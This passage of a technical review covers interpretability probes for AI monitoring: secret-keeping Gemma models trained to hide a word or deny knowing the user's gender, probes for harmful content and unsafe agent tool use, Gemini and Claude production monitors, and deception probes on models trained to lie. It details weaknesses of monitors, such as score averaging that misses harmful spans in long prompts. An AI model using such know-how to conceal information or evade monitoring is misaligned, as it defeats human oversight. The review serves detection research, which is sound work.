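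### A word the model won't say

The facts so far came from the input, but safety researchers also want to find things that a model learned in training and won't reveal. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, built a simple test case based on the party game Taboo. They trained 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B, each to give hints about one secret word without saying it. Each secret word appeared in neither the training conversations nor the prompts, so the copy had to infer it from the hints it learned to give.

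The researchers used the logit lens to read the secret word from the model's hidden states. In the example they plot, the probability of the secret word "smile" peaks around layers 30 to 37 of 42, although the model never says it. The peak often falls on tokens that are easy to predict from the sentence so far, such as "a" or "the". They therefore used layer 32, about 76% of the way through the model, averaged each candidate token's probability over the whole response, and excluded tokens the model had written.

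The lens ranked the secret word first in 16.5% of attempts and in the top five in 35%. Over ten prompts per model, the word appeared in the top five at least once for 75% of the models. Asking for the word directly never worked. But another language model that just read the hints guessed the word 54.5% of the time, so in this game the text was more revealing than the lens.

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) later ran a stricter test in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. Training only on a narrow game can leave an unnaturally strong trace in the hidden states, and they report that this made reading those states unrealistically effective in an earlier draft of the paper. For the new test, they added ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data. A small language model, acting as auditor, saw one exchange and had one guess at the word. They then gave the auditor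 the 100 tokens that the logit lens ranked highest at layer 32, read from the markers that open the audited model's turn.

When the user had asked for a hint, the lens raised the auditor's success from 42% to 84%. Tokens read the same way from the original Gemma, which had no secret, lowered success to 19%, so the useful signal came from the secret-keeping model. When the user had demanded the word outright, success rose only from 1% to 4%. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse such a demand without retrieving the word. A monitor that checks for a secret only during refusals may therefore miss it.

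The logit lens also missed some information that the hidden states contained in a form it handled badly. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained a language model to take another model's hidden states as input and answer questions about them in plain language. On prompts that demanded the word, this oracle named it 21% of the time from the other model's states halfway through its layers, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that read the model's internals.

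A different secret was easier to recover under direct questioning. Cywiński and colleagues trained other copies of Gemma to answer as if they knew the user's gender but deny knowing it. At layer 23, just over halfway through the model, they used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a hidden state down into a small number of active features, and gave the auditor descriptions of those features. The auditor then identified the gender 87% of the time while the model was denying any knowledge, compared with 50% for guessing. They read these states at the user's own words, such as "I" and "my", rather than at the start of the reply, so the fact's position in the text may matter as much as the layer.

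Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, repeated the word game with Qwen3-8B and found that the oracle reading the hidden states can be the source of failure. They trained some oracles on states from the same models those oracles would later examine. For models that freely gave hints, the standard oracle found the secret word in 94% of cases, while an oracle trained on a model with the same secret found it in only 35%. Linear probes could still find the word inside the failing oracle, so it had received the information but learned not to report it.

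Their probes on the secret-keeping models themselves were almost perfect, even when the conversation had nothing to do with the game. But Bersia and Gaintseva point out that the same fine-tuned models appeared in both the training and test data. A probe could therefore succeed by identifying the model, without detecting the secret word.

### From colours to deception

Much of this applies to safety tools. Facts that nobody asked about can still be present at the last layer. If a monitor needs a fact that was in the prompt, such as the mention of a weapon, Fedzechkina and colleagues' results are a reason to expect that a probe can find it at many layers.

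Deception is harder to trace than the colour of a sphere, which is given in the picture and doesn't depend on what the model does. Whether an answer is deceptive depends on how what the model says relates to what it represents as true. The model has to compute that relation, if it represents it at all, and may do so only partway through an answer. Other researchers have recovered the truth from models that answer falsely, but a model can represent the correct answer without representing that it is misleading anyone.

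The secret-word models come closer, since they do conceal something. But the researchers planted the secret, knew what it was, and in the word game chose one that fits into a single token. Cywiński and colleagues warn that secrets that arise more naturally in training may be spread more widely through the model and harder to extract. Most of these models are also small, with 3 to 32 billion parameters. The exception is Llama 3.3 70B, which followed encoded instructions in a third experiment by Cywiński and colleagues. They could read only its layer 50, the one layer with a ready-made sparse autoencoder.

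Labels for harm are also less trustworthy than labels for colour. In *The First to Know*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on the logits for an answer's first token to separate attempts to elicit harmful content from safe requests. The AUROC was 0.97 with LLaVA-7B, but a probe on the text embeddings of CLIP, a much simpler model that only matches pictures with captions, reached 0.96. The attacks often contained phrases such as "without leaving a trace", which the safe requests lacked. Fedzechkina and colleagues could rule out such clues for background objects because they knew everything in the scene and never mentioned those objects in the question.

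## Probes for harmful content at each layer

Studies of harmful content take their labels from people or from other models, because nobody can list everything that makes a request harmful the way Fedzechkina and colleagues could list every object in their pictures. The studies train a separate probe at each layer and plot the scores against depth. If later layers remove safety-relevant information, the scores should fall towards the output. Two of the three studies below report a fall, but the one that quantifies it found a drop of only about two points, which could have several causes.

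The method comes from work on image classifiers. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, trained probes at successive layers of networks such as ResNet-50 and found that the error decreased at almost every layer. Those networks had learned to predict the same labels as the probes, so we would expect the labels to become easier to predict with each layer. A language model learns to predict the next token, which doesn't require harmfulness to be easiest to predict from the last layer.

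### Three comparisons of layers

In *Agent Safety From Within*, Jiao and Anderson (2026) trained logistic regressions on the hidden states of Qwen3-4B as it read 9,487 trajectories, which are complete records of an AI agent's instructions, tool calls and results. The trajectories came from six benchmarks, and 3,996 of them were unsafe. The agent in the record was often a model other than Qwen3-4B.

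*LLM Safety From Within* (Jiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used the same model for ordinary content moderation, with about 236,500 prompts and responses from seven datasets. *ForeSight* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) had Llama-3.1-8B answer risky prompts and three other models judge whether each complete answer was harmful, then tried to predict that verdict from Llama's hidden state at the first generated token.

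The scores in the table are macro-F1 out of 100, which averages the F1 for harmful cases and the F1 for harmless ones.

| Study | Model | Data | Token position | Single-layer probe | Best single layer | Last layer | Layers combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiao and Anderson | Qwen3-4B | Agent trajectories | Last token, joined to the average of all tokens | Logistic regression | 80.9 (layer 22 of 36) | 79.0 | 86.2 |
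| Jiao and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Prompts and responses | Average of all tokens | Logistic regression | About 79 (middle layers) | Lower (plotted only) | 86.7 |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | The model's own answers to risky prompts | First generated token | Linear | 59.9 (layer not named) | 60.9 | 73.1 |

In the first row, the single-layer scores come from validation data, but the combined score comes from the test set. The layer 22 probe scored 80.7 on the test set.

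Layer 22 is 61% of the way through Qwen3-4B. In Llama-3.1-8B, the best layer for the same task was layer 16 of 32. Both research teams attribute the decline in later layers to the final layers specialising in next-token prediction.

A drop of 1.9 points would matter little in practice. When Jiao and Anderson trained their probe on five benchmarks and tested it on the sixth, the average score was 62.6 instead of 80.7. Training data that doesn't resemble real use can therefore lower a probe's score much more than attaching the probe to the last layer.

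To decide which layers to modify, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *UpSafe°C*, train a linear probe on the last token's state at every layer and rank the layers by the probe's log loss on held-out prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they mark the three with the lowest loss. Log loss has an advantage over F1 for comparing layers because it also reflects changes in the probe's confidence that don't change its classifications. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, 1 minus the loss in bits also estimates the usable information at that layer.

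### When the last layer does as well

The result in the table's bottom row is weaker evidence against any decline than it looks. The last layer beats the "best" single layer by a point, so Wang and colleagues either didn't pick the best layer by its test score or left the last layer out of the search.

The paper doesn't say how the layer was chosen. Other settings, such as regularisation strength, were selected by performance on a validation set, so the layer probably was too. If so, the layer that performed best on the validation set did slightly worse than the last layer on the test set.

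With datasets this small, a search over 32 layers could easily pick a layer that scored highest by chance instead of the best one. Wang and colleagues kept only answers on which all three judges agreed, which left between 408 and 792 per dataset for Llama-3.1-8B. They report putting a tenth of these, about 40 to 80 answers, into the validation set. For probes with about 71% accuracy, the standard error on a set that size is 5 to 7 percentage points. The result is compatible with a flat curve or with a drop as small as the one in Qwen3-4B.

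The task may favour late layers. Whether an answer is harmful depends largely on whether the model complies. The last layer's state at the first generated token determines the second token, so the start of a refusal is probably detectable there. Wang and colleagues also found false alarms on sensitive prompts that the model had answered safely, which suggests that their classifier detects risky requests as well as harmful answers.

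### Different harms in different places

A layer can be good for detecting one kind of harm and poor for another, and an average over all kinds can hide this. *Multilingual Safety Signals Are Multi-Layered* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) used sparse autoencoders to see which features harmful requests activated at four layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Layer 3 had mostly features for individual words and phrases, such as spying or lying. Layer 7 had features for concrete scenarios such as bomb making, layer 11 for fraud and hiding evidence, and layer 15 for broad categories such as illegal activity and abuse. Phishing requests produced strong activations at layers 7, 11 and 15, while malware requests did so mainly at layer 15.

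This suggests, but doesn't prove, that probes for phishing and malware might belong at different layers. Each layer has its own autoencoder with its own features, so some of the differences may come from the autoencoders. Strong activation on phishing requests also doesn't guarantee that a probe could separate them from harmless questions about phishing. All four layers are in the first half of the model, so the comparison can't show what happens near the output.

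Li and colleagues also measured how strongly each layer affects refusals. They scaled a layer's attention module and MLP down and then up by 20%, and compared how many of 2,000 harmful requests per language the model refused each time. Layer 8 mattered in many of the 18 languages, but layers 12 to 14 stood out for Japanese and Korean, and layers 18, 19 and 29 for Dutch. These differences are a reason to test a probe in every language it will monitor. The results don't show where to place the probe, because the layer with the most influence on refusals may not be the one where harmful content is easiest to detect.

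Different harms can also lie along different directions within one layer. Jiao and Anderson studied this with matched pairs of trajectories. In 258 pairs, the agent faced the same scenario with the same tools but produced harmful content in only one of the two trajectories. In another 180 pairs, the messages and the final action were identical, and only the description of the tool the agent called differed. For example, a tool for logging in to Twitter normally labels its two inputs as a username and a password. The unsafe version labels them "u" and "p", with no explanation of which should receive the password.

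At each layer, Jiao and Anderson took the difference between the average last-token states of the unsafe and safe trajectories, and measured how often this direction ranked the unsafe member of a new pair higher. For unsafe tool use, accuracy reached 98% in general-purpose models, compared with 50% for guessing. The signal peaked in the middle layers and declined towards the last layer. When they made the same edit to a tool that the agent never called, the direction picked out the edited version only 54% of the time. The direction therefore doesn't respond to every vague description in the prompt, but it may still be detecting a vague description of the tool in use, which is a much narrower property than unsafe tool use.

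At most layers, the direction for unsafe tool use was almost perpendicular to the one for harmful content. Jiao and Anderson estimated each direction from separate halves of its pairs and got fairly similar results, so noise doesn't explain the difference. A probe trained only on harmful content could therefore miss unsafe tool use at all of these layers.

Guard models are language models fine-tuned to label content as safe or unsafe, and most were trained on ordinary messages. The output scores of the three guards that Jiao and Anderson tested ranked the tool-use pairs no better than chance, but a direction in the guards' hidden states ranked up to 94% of them correctly. This comparison favours the hidden states because the researchers fitted the direction to labelled pairs of the same kind. Even so, the hidden states contained information about the difference between the tools that the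 output scores did not reflect.

A classifier can also correctly flag a trajectory as unsafe for the wrong reason. In one unsafe trajectory, a patient asks an agent to optimise the settings of a neural implant, and the agent changes them without authorisation. Jiao and Anderson's classifier gave a score of 0.81 right after the patient's request, before the agent had acted. A monitor with a threshold of 0.5 would have stopped the agent because of the request, and might also have stopped an agent that was going to refuse.

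### What a drop of two points can mean

Suppose a harmfulness probe scores 81 at layer 22 and 79 at the last layer. The easiest explanation to check is chance. Jiao and Anderson report a 95% interval of ±1.9 points for their probe on the test set, which happens to be as large as the drop. But that interval applies to a single probe's score, and two probes tested on the same examples will tend to find the same ones hard. The uncertainty in the comparison depends on how often exactly one of them is right. If this happens on $m$ of $n$ examples, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is at most

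$$\frac{\sqrt{m}}{n}.$$

The layer curve comes from the roughly 7,600 trajectories outside the test set. If the probes at the two layers disagreed on a tenth of them, the standard error would be about 0.36 points, and a 1.9-point drop in accuracy would be hard to explain by chance. The actual score is noisier because it weights the smallest benchmark (571 trajectories) the same as the largest (2,293). Picking the highest of several dozen layer scores also tends to exaggerate the peak. A developer could rule out chance by choosing the layer on one set of data, comparing it with the last layer on another, and reporting an interval for the difference. Jiao and Anderson report such intervals for other comparisons but not for this one.

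Another possible cause is that the vectors grow longer with depth. Logistic regression often includes a penalty proportional to $\lVert w \rVert^2$. If the states become ten times longer, weights a tenth as large produce the same scores, and the penalty is 100 times smaller. The same penalty setting therefore constrains the probe much less at a late layer than at an early one, which can lead to overfitting. Jiao and Anderson rescaled the states and tried six penalty strengths, so vector length is unlikely to explain their drop. Jiao and colleagues describe no such rescaling.

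Averaging over tokens creates a further problem if the first token has an extremely long vector. A first vector of length 1,000 contributes a vector of length 10 to the average over a 100-token prompt, but only 5 over a 200-token prompt. If the other tokens' vectors have a length of about 1, most of the variation in the average comes from the number of tokens in the prompt. This would make probes less accurate at the middle layers, where the first vector is longest relative to the others, and so make a decline in accuracy at later layers look smaller than it is. Leaving the first token out of the average avoids this problem.

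The drop could also come from the last token's state specialising in predicting the next token. In that case, a probe on the last token should get worse with depth, while probes on earlier tokens should not. This comparison is less useful at the last layer, where every token's state is used only to predict the token after it. Jiao and Anderson's probe reads both the last token and the average over all tokens, and its score still declines slightly.

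Jiao and Anderson ran a more revealing test by fine-tuning Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B to write "safe" or "unsafe" after each trajectory, then training new probes on the fine-tuned models. The layer where probes performed best moved from 22 to 33 of 36 in Qwen and from 16 to 32, the last layer, in Llama. Late layers can therefore represent harmfulness well when the output depends on it. This makes specialisation the best-supported explanation for the small decline in ordinary models. The result doesn't show whether the specialised layers drop the information or only make it harder to read.

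*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) compares two ways of getting a verdict from models that Anthropic trains to screen prompts and answers. The model can give its verdict as a next token, through the existing unembedding matrix, or through a value head, a small set of new parameters trained for the purpose. The next-token version worked better for both prompts and answers, especially for prompts. The paper suggests that this version makes better use of what the model learned in its original training.

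The late layers might also convert harmfulness into a form that a linear probe can't read, as in the example where only the combination of two bits determined whether a request was harmful. If so, a slightly more flexible probe should close the gap between the layers. One can test this by training the same small neural network at both layers, then repeating the training with random labels as a control. But flexible probes need a lot of data. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, an existing method that extends linear probes with polynomial terms averaged about 55 on Llama-3.1-8B, lower than either single-layer probe in the table. With only a few hundred training examples per dataset, the extra flexibility may have hurt performance more than it helped.

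If the gap remains after all these checks, it probably reflects a real loss of information, though only of information that the tested probes could have used. Conditional probing tests for this loss directly by giving the probe layer 22 as well as the last layer. It needs a control, because additional inputs can help a probe whatever layer they come from. Replacing layer 22 with layer 35, which is almost a copy of the last layer, would measure that effect. None of the three studies reports this comparison.

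### What combining layers adds

In all three studies, combining layers gained much more than the last layer lost. The gain was 5.5 points on the test set for Jiao and Anderson, about 8 for Jiao and colleagues, and 13 for Wang and colleagues. These gains don't show how much information a single layer has lost.

Jiao and colleagues selected the most informative dimensions of each layer by training a probe with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero. They joined the selected dimensions from all layers, gave more weight to layers whose own probes had done well, and trained a neural network with two or three hidden layers on the result. The single-layer probes were linear, so the 8 points reflect both the additional layers and the more flexible classifier. Training the same network on a single layer would separate the two effects, but none of the three papers reports doing this.

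Jiao and Anderson also tried leaving out the late layers, which makes their results more informative. Their combined classifier scored 86.2 with all layers and 85.3 with only the layers up to 22, so nearly all the gain over the probe at layer 22 was available without any later layer. The probe at the best single layer also scored well below the combined classifier, so the gain can't measure what the late layers lose. A simpler method, which averages the predictions of several of their linear probes, scored 85.4.

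The gain from combining layers also shrank after the models were fine-tuned to write "safe" or "unsafe", from 5.5 points to 2.2 for Qwen and from 3.8 to 1.6 for Llama. This training seems to make a single layer hold most of the information a classifier would otherwise have to collect from several.

Some of the benefit comes from making the classifier easier to train. On one of Wang and colleagues' datasets, a classifier given the full hidden states from all layers scored 73.5. Keeping only the dimensions that seemed most relevant raised the score to 75.7, and replacing those with 648 averages over groups of similar dimensions raised it to 78.5. Both steps discard information, but they probably help because a classifier with a few hundred training examples overfits when it has tens of thousands of inputs.

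The data processing inequality leads to the same conclusion, because combining late states with all the states of an earlier layer can't add Shannon information about the prompt. Combining them can only make the existing information easier to use.

Using more layers does not always help. Li and colleagues built a filter that removes examples likely to weaken a model's safety training from fine-tuning data. It scores each example at one layer that matters across languages and two layers specific to the example's language. In three of four models, this filter led to fewer harmful answers after fine-tuning than a single-layer method did. Relative to the number of harmful answers after random data selection, Qwen3-8B produced 56.4% as many with the single-layer method and 46.5% with the filter. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the single-layer method was marginally better, at 31.5% against 31.8%.

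### What developers disclose about their own monitors

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind describe probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probes read a single fixed layer "from the middle of the model". The researchers don't say which layer, and their main results compare probe designs and language-model classifiers, not layers. The findings informed the probes Google has deployed in user-facing versions of Gemini.

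Their results show how much a probe's success can depend on how it combines token scores. A linear probe that averaged its scores over all tokens missed 99.1% of harmful requests hidden in very long prompts full of computer code. This is expected, because a few high scores barely change the average of a long prompt. Suppose 100 tokens in a 900,000-token prompt each score 10 and the rest score −1. The average is then about −0.999, almost the same as for a harmless prompt.

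Another linear probe, trained in the same way, computed a moving average along the prompt and took its highest value. It missed only 1.7% of the hidden requests, but the false alarm rate on long harmless prompts rose from 0.5% to 13.6%. The selected design scores tokens with a small neural network, computes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest. It missed 3.0% of the hidden requests and raised false alarms on 1.2% of the long harmless prompts. All of these probes read the same layer, so the first one did not fail because the layer lacked the information.

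Kramár and colleagues trained each probe design from 100 random starting points. Their error measure gives a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a missed attack. Choosing the run that did best on validation data, instead of the median run, reduced the test error by 0.3 percentage points for a typical design and by 0.8 on average. Changing the design reduced the error much more, from 6.4% for the averaging linear probe to 2.5% for the best probe. Comparing layers with nonlinear probes would also require several runs per layer, because a small difference could come from the starting point.

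When Gemini 2.5 Flash re-examined the 8% of prompts on which the probe was least certain, the two together had a lower error than either alone, although the error bars were wide.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) defines probes for one layer and for several. On Claude Sonnet 4, the researchers used a linear probe on the states of all layers joined end to end, which avoids having to choose a layer. The probe scores every token as the model writes its answer. During training, the researchers averaged these scores over a sliding window so that one unusually high score could not make a whole conversation look harmful.

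In the complete system, this probe screens all conversations and passes suspicious ones to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate classifier model. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe and the separate model detect partly different signals, so together they can be more robust than either alone. The system flagged 0.05% of real traffic in a test with blocking turned off. It used about a fortieth as much compute as an earlier version that checked every conversation with a full classifier model.

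A good score for a probe on all layers doesn't show which layers it needed. To find out how much, if anything, the late layers contribute, a developer would have to retrain the probe without them. Neither Google nor Anthropic seems to have published a layer-by-layer curve for the monitor it deploys. The two curves that show a decline both come from Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, so outsiders can't tell whether harmfulness also becomes slightly harder to detect in the late layers of Gemini or Claude.

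## Probes for deception and truth at each layer

Deceptive answers are harder to label than harmful requests, because nobody can look up what a model represents as true. Researchers therefore train deception probes on substitutes that are easier to label. Because the substitutes differ, the curves of probe performance across layers measure different things.

### What the probes learn to predict

Suppose a user tells a model to lie and then shows it the sentence "The city of Paris is in Spain", and the model answers "True". A probe could learn from the same hidden state that the sentence is false, that the model was told to lie, or that the instruction calls for the answer "True". None of these is deception in the everyday sense, because the user asked for the false answer and isn't misled by it.

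Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, and Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, used the simplest label, which is whether a statement is true. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) told models to judge statements honestly, neutrally or deceptively, and trained probes to predict the "True" or "False" answer that the instruction called for. Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, labeled whether a model was arguing for a wrong answer they had assigned it. In *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, Lim, Leow and Chia (2026) counted a model as deceptive when it withheld a secret word because the prompt told it to.

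In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, tested probes on strategic deception, which means misleading someone in pursuit of a goal. The probes had been trained to detect whether an instruction asked for honesty or dishonesty, but they transferred well to strategic deception, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999, according to Jayabahu's *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026). In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues reused some of the Apollo scenarios, such as concealing insider trading. They chose layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B because probes there transferred best between different kinds of true and false statements.

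| Study | Model | What the label records | Where the signal is clearest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adarsh and colleagues | Several | The statement is true | Middle layers |
| Poulis and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | The statement is true | From layer 4 of 32 for simple facts, much later for arithmetic |
| Long and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B | The answer the instruction calls for | Near layer 14 of 32 and layer 21 of 42 |
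| Boxo and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek models | The model argues for a wrong answer | About two-thirds of the way through |
| Lim and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | The model withholds a word as told | Layers 7–8 and 23–31 of 36 (features, not probes) |
| Ying and colleagues | Llama-3.3-70B | Several kinds of falsehood and lying | Layer 33 of 80 (chosen for transfer) |

### Where the curves peak

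Boxo and colleagues took multiple-choice questions on subjects such as philosophy, marketing and nutrition from the MMLU benchmark, and had each model write a persuasive argument for one of the options. They then used a logistic regression on the last token's hidden state to distinguish arguments for wrong options from arguments for right ones. They tested four Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and two DeepSeek models, distilled for reasoning, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

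Probe accuracy was close to 50% in the early layers, peaked about two-thirds of the way through the model and then declined slightly. The peak was below 70% in the smallest models, about 80% in the 7B and 14B Qwen models, and about 90% in the 7B DeepSeek model. Boxo and colleagues give no figure for the late decline, and every explanation for a falling harmfulness curve could also apply here.

Long and colleagues trained a separate probe for each layer and each instruction, using the last token before the answer, and tested it on topics it had not seen in training. They used two types of probe, logistic regression and TTPD, which Bürger and colleagues developed in 2024 to separate truth from polarity (whether a statement contains "not"). On simple statements, accuracy peaked near layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B (44% of the way through the model) and layer 21 in Gemma-2-9B (50%).

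In their layer-by-layer tables, which don't specify the test sets, TTPD accuracy fell only slightly in Llama's later layers. Under the deceptive instruction, it went from 80.4% at layer 15 to 77.9% at the last layer, and under the truthful instruction, from 83.6% at layer 17 to 81.6%. In Gemma, it fell from 87.1% at layer 24 to 74.6% at layer 32, where the table ends, under the deceptive instruction, but stayed at about 85% under the truthful one. Logistic regression on the same deceptive prompts went from 70.1% to 72.0%, with a spread of about 7 points. The fall in Gemma may therefore be limited to the one direction that TTPD uses, rather than affecting everything a linear probe could find.

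A high probe score in an early layer can also be misleading. In Llama-3.1-8B, Poulis and colleagues found that probes for simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" were almost perfect from layer 4. When they applied these probes to negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, meaning that the probes ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones.

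The model behind TTPD explains how this can happen. It describes a hidden state as

$$h \approx \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P,$$

where $\mu$ is an average state, $\tau$ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and $p$ is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The vector $t_G$ encodes truth in general, and $t_P$ encodes truth with its sign reversed by negation. If training contains only affirmative statements, $p$ is always 1 and a probe can't distinguish the two. If $t_P$ dominates at that layer, the probe's score reverses on negated statements. At layer 7, $t_P$ accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variance and $t_G$ for about 10%. They were level at layer 12, and $t_G$ dominated by the middle layers, where probes trained on affirmative statements also began to work on negated ones.

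The probes from early layers may have detected little more than whether a city and a country belong together. Probes from later layers also pointed in more similar directions, which Poulis and colleagues interpret as the model's representation of truth becoming stable. For simple facts, then, truth is easier to separate from wording in later layers. The signal for arithmetic, or for counting how many of five cities are in Germany, appeared much later in the model than the signal for simple facts. A developer who chose a layer using simple facts alone might therefore place the probe too early to detect whether harder statements are true.

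### Removing one direction after another

Boxo and colleagues also counted the directions from which a probe could read their label. They used iterative nullspace projection, which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020. It repeats the subtraction used in amnesic probing:

1. Train a linear classifier on the hidden states and take its weight vector $w_1$.
2. Subtract from every hidden state its component along $w_1$. All the states now lie in the nullspace of $w_1$, the set of vectors to which $w_1$ gives a score of zero.
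3. Train a new classifier on the remaining states, take its weight vector $w_2$, and subtract the component along $w_2$.
4. Continue until a new classifier does no better than guessing.

It took about 20 rounds of removing a probe's direction and training a new probe for accuracy to fall to chance in Qwen 3B, and nearly 100 in DeepSeek 7B and Qwen 14B. Subtracting one probe's direction therefore does not remove the information. Likewise, a late layer that cancelled one direction could leave dozens of others for a new probe to find.

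A count of 100 directions can come from fewer than 100 copies of the fact, because the method can count the same copy more than once. Suppose $s$ is 1 for a deceptive argument and −1 for an honest one, $n$ is noise from a standard normal distribution, and the hidden state is $(s+n,\ n)$. The model has stored $s$ only once, in the first coordinate. The best classifier subtracts the second coordinate from the first, which cancels the noise and recovers $s$ exactly. Projecting out that classifier's direction leaves a value proportional to $s + 2n$, from which a new classifier still gets 69% of cases right. The method therefore counts two directions, although deleting the first coordinate alone would have removed $s$ completely.

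Ying and colleagues used the same method to look for differences between directions. Training on all their kinds of falsehood together, they first extracted five perpendicular directions that worked across them. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical statements to 100% on insider trading. After removing directions that several kinds shared, they found others that worked for only one kind and were close to chance on the rest. A late layer could weaken some of these directions and strengthen others, and a curve for one kind of falsehood would miss that. Boxo and colleagues counted directions for each model, not for each layer, so their numbers don't show whether redundancy falls towards the output.

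The procedure can't show that their probes detect deception rather than something correlated with it, though they also present it as a check for this. An argument for a wrong answer may contain weaker reasoning or odd claims, and a model could represent those properties along many directions too.

### Does the lie begin in the late layers?

Long and colleagues suggest that a model told to lie keeps the facts and changes its choice of token at a late stage. They say their probes can't prove this causally. Their evidence is much stronger for the facts surviving than for the change coming late.

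Under the deceptive instruction, the instructed answer is always the opposite of the truth, so a linear probe for one becomes an equally accurate probe for the other if we reverse the sign of its weights. The accuracy curve for the instructed answer is therefore also the curve for truth, and in Llama it hardly falls. But for the same reason, it can't show at which layer the model turns the true answer into the false one.

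Long and colleagues also write that a single hyperplane in the middle of the model predicts the instructed answer under all three instructions. The method they describe wouldn't establish this, because it trains a separate probe for each instruction. If the claim were true, it would be evidence against a late change, since the state at layer 14 would already contain the reversed answer.

A second measurement also points to the middle layers. Long and colleagues decomposed hidden states into sparse-autoencoder features and compared the average features under truthful, deceptive and neutral instructions. In Llama, the truthful and deceptive averages diverged sharply between layers 10 and 16, while the truthful and neutral averages stayed similar throughout. The deceptive prompts contain words such as "dishonest" and "incorrectly", so part of this difference may be the model's representation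 of the instruction. Some of the most responsive features were active under the truthful instruction at layer 16 and under the deceptive one at layer 32. Long and colleagues propose that middle layers suppress the truth and late layers amplify the lie, but they did not test this with an intervention.

Another weakness of the labels is that the models often did not give the answer they were instructed to give. When told to lie, Llama-3.1-8B still judged 10% of affirmative statements and 32% of negated ones correctly, and Gemma-2-9B judged 44% of the negated ones correctly.

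In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) did intervene on the model, at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B under the deceptive instruction. They ranked sparse-autoencoder features by how closely each aligned with a truth probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each feature. Only about 12% of the top features appeared in both rankings. Removing 16 of these shared features changed 13% of answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe changed about 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. Across five resamples of the data, the gap between shared and probe-only features was smaller, at 10.5% of answers against 5.9%.

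Some of the information the probe detects at mid-depth therefore influences the answer. But removing it did not make the model honest. In a test on 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way, while accuracy did not rise. Tiwari and colleagues intervened at one layer, so their experiment can't show where the reversal occurs either.

### Truth in models trained to answer falsely

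Training can produce a model that answers falsely in certain situations without an instruction to lie in the prompt. Mallen and Belrose (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, fine-tuned models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, and to answer correctly otherwise. Probes in the middle layers usually tracked the correct answer even when the model gave a wrong one, while probes in later layers sometimes tracked the model's output.

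Later work by Jayabahu shows how a probe on a late layer can track the model's output even when the truth is still readable. The experiment uses a game in which the system prompt states a secret bit, for example that an access flag is set to 1. The user claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. A model that plays well tells allies the truth and rivals the opposite. Each prompt also assigns random letters to 0 and 1, so a probe can't succeed by detecting which letter comes next.

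If the training data contain only allies, the true bit and the answer the game calls for are always equal. A probe trained on these examples could be reading either, and on rival trials the two are opposites. The same scores then give

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{answer}} = 1 - \text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}}.$$

We should therefore expect a probe that has learned the answer to have an AUROC for truth close to 0, so a score that low isn't evidence that the model has lost information about the truth.

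A small example shows why this could happen in late layers. Let $t$ be 1 or −1 for the true bit, let $a$ be 1 or −1 for the answer, and suppose the hidden state is $(t,\ ka)$, where $k$ grows as the model prepares its output. With allies only, $t$ and $a$ are equal, and a logistic regression that penalises large weights chooses weights proportional to $(1, k)$. On a rival trial $a = -t$, so the score is proportional to

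$$t + k^2 a = (1 - k^2)\,t.$$

The AUROC is 1 when $k$ is below 1 and 0 when $k$ is above 1, even though $t$ stays the same. A probe trained on both allies and rivals, with the true bit as its label, puts all its weight on the first coordinate and scores perfectly at every $k$. In a real model, other variation would make the drop in AUROC more gradual.

Jayabahu's main results fit this pattern. Reinforcement learning produced versions of Gemma-2-9B that lied on every rival trial. On those trials, the probe trained only on allies worked in earlier layers, but it began to decline partway through the model and was inverted at the last layer, with an average AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit. The probe trained on both allies and rivals reached 1.000 by layer 4 and stayed there through the last layer. In a Llama-3.1-8B model trained on the same game, the ally-only probe was completely inverted at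 layers 18 to 21 of 32. If the inverted probe is reading the answer, the lie is already prominent just past the middle of the model, which again counts against a very late change.

The perfect score at the last layer also shows that the truth itself is linearly readable there. The true bit is the XOR of the answer and the user's role, so a linear probe could not have ranked every trial correctly if the layer held only those two facts in linear form. This rules out a form of loss that was possible in the earlier example of harmful requests presented as fiction.

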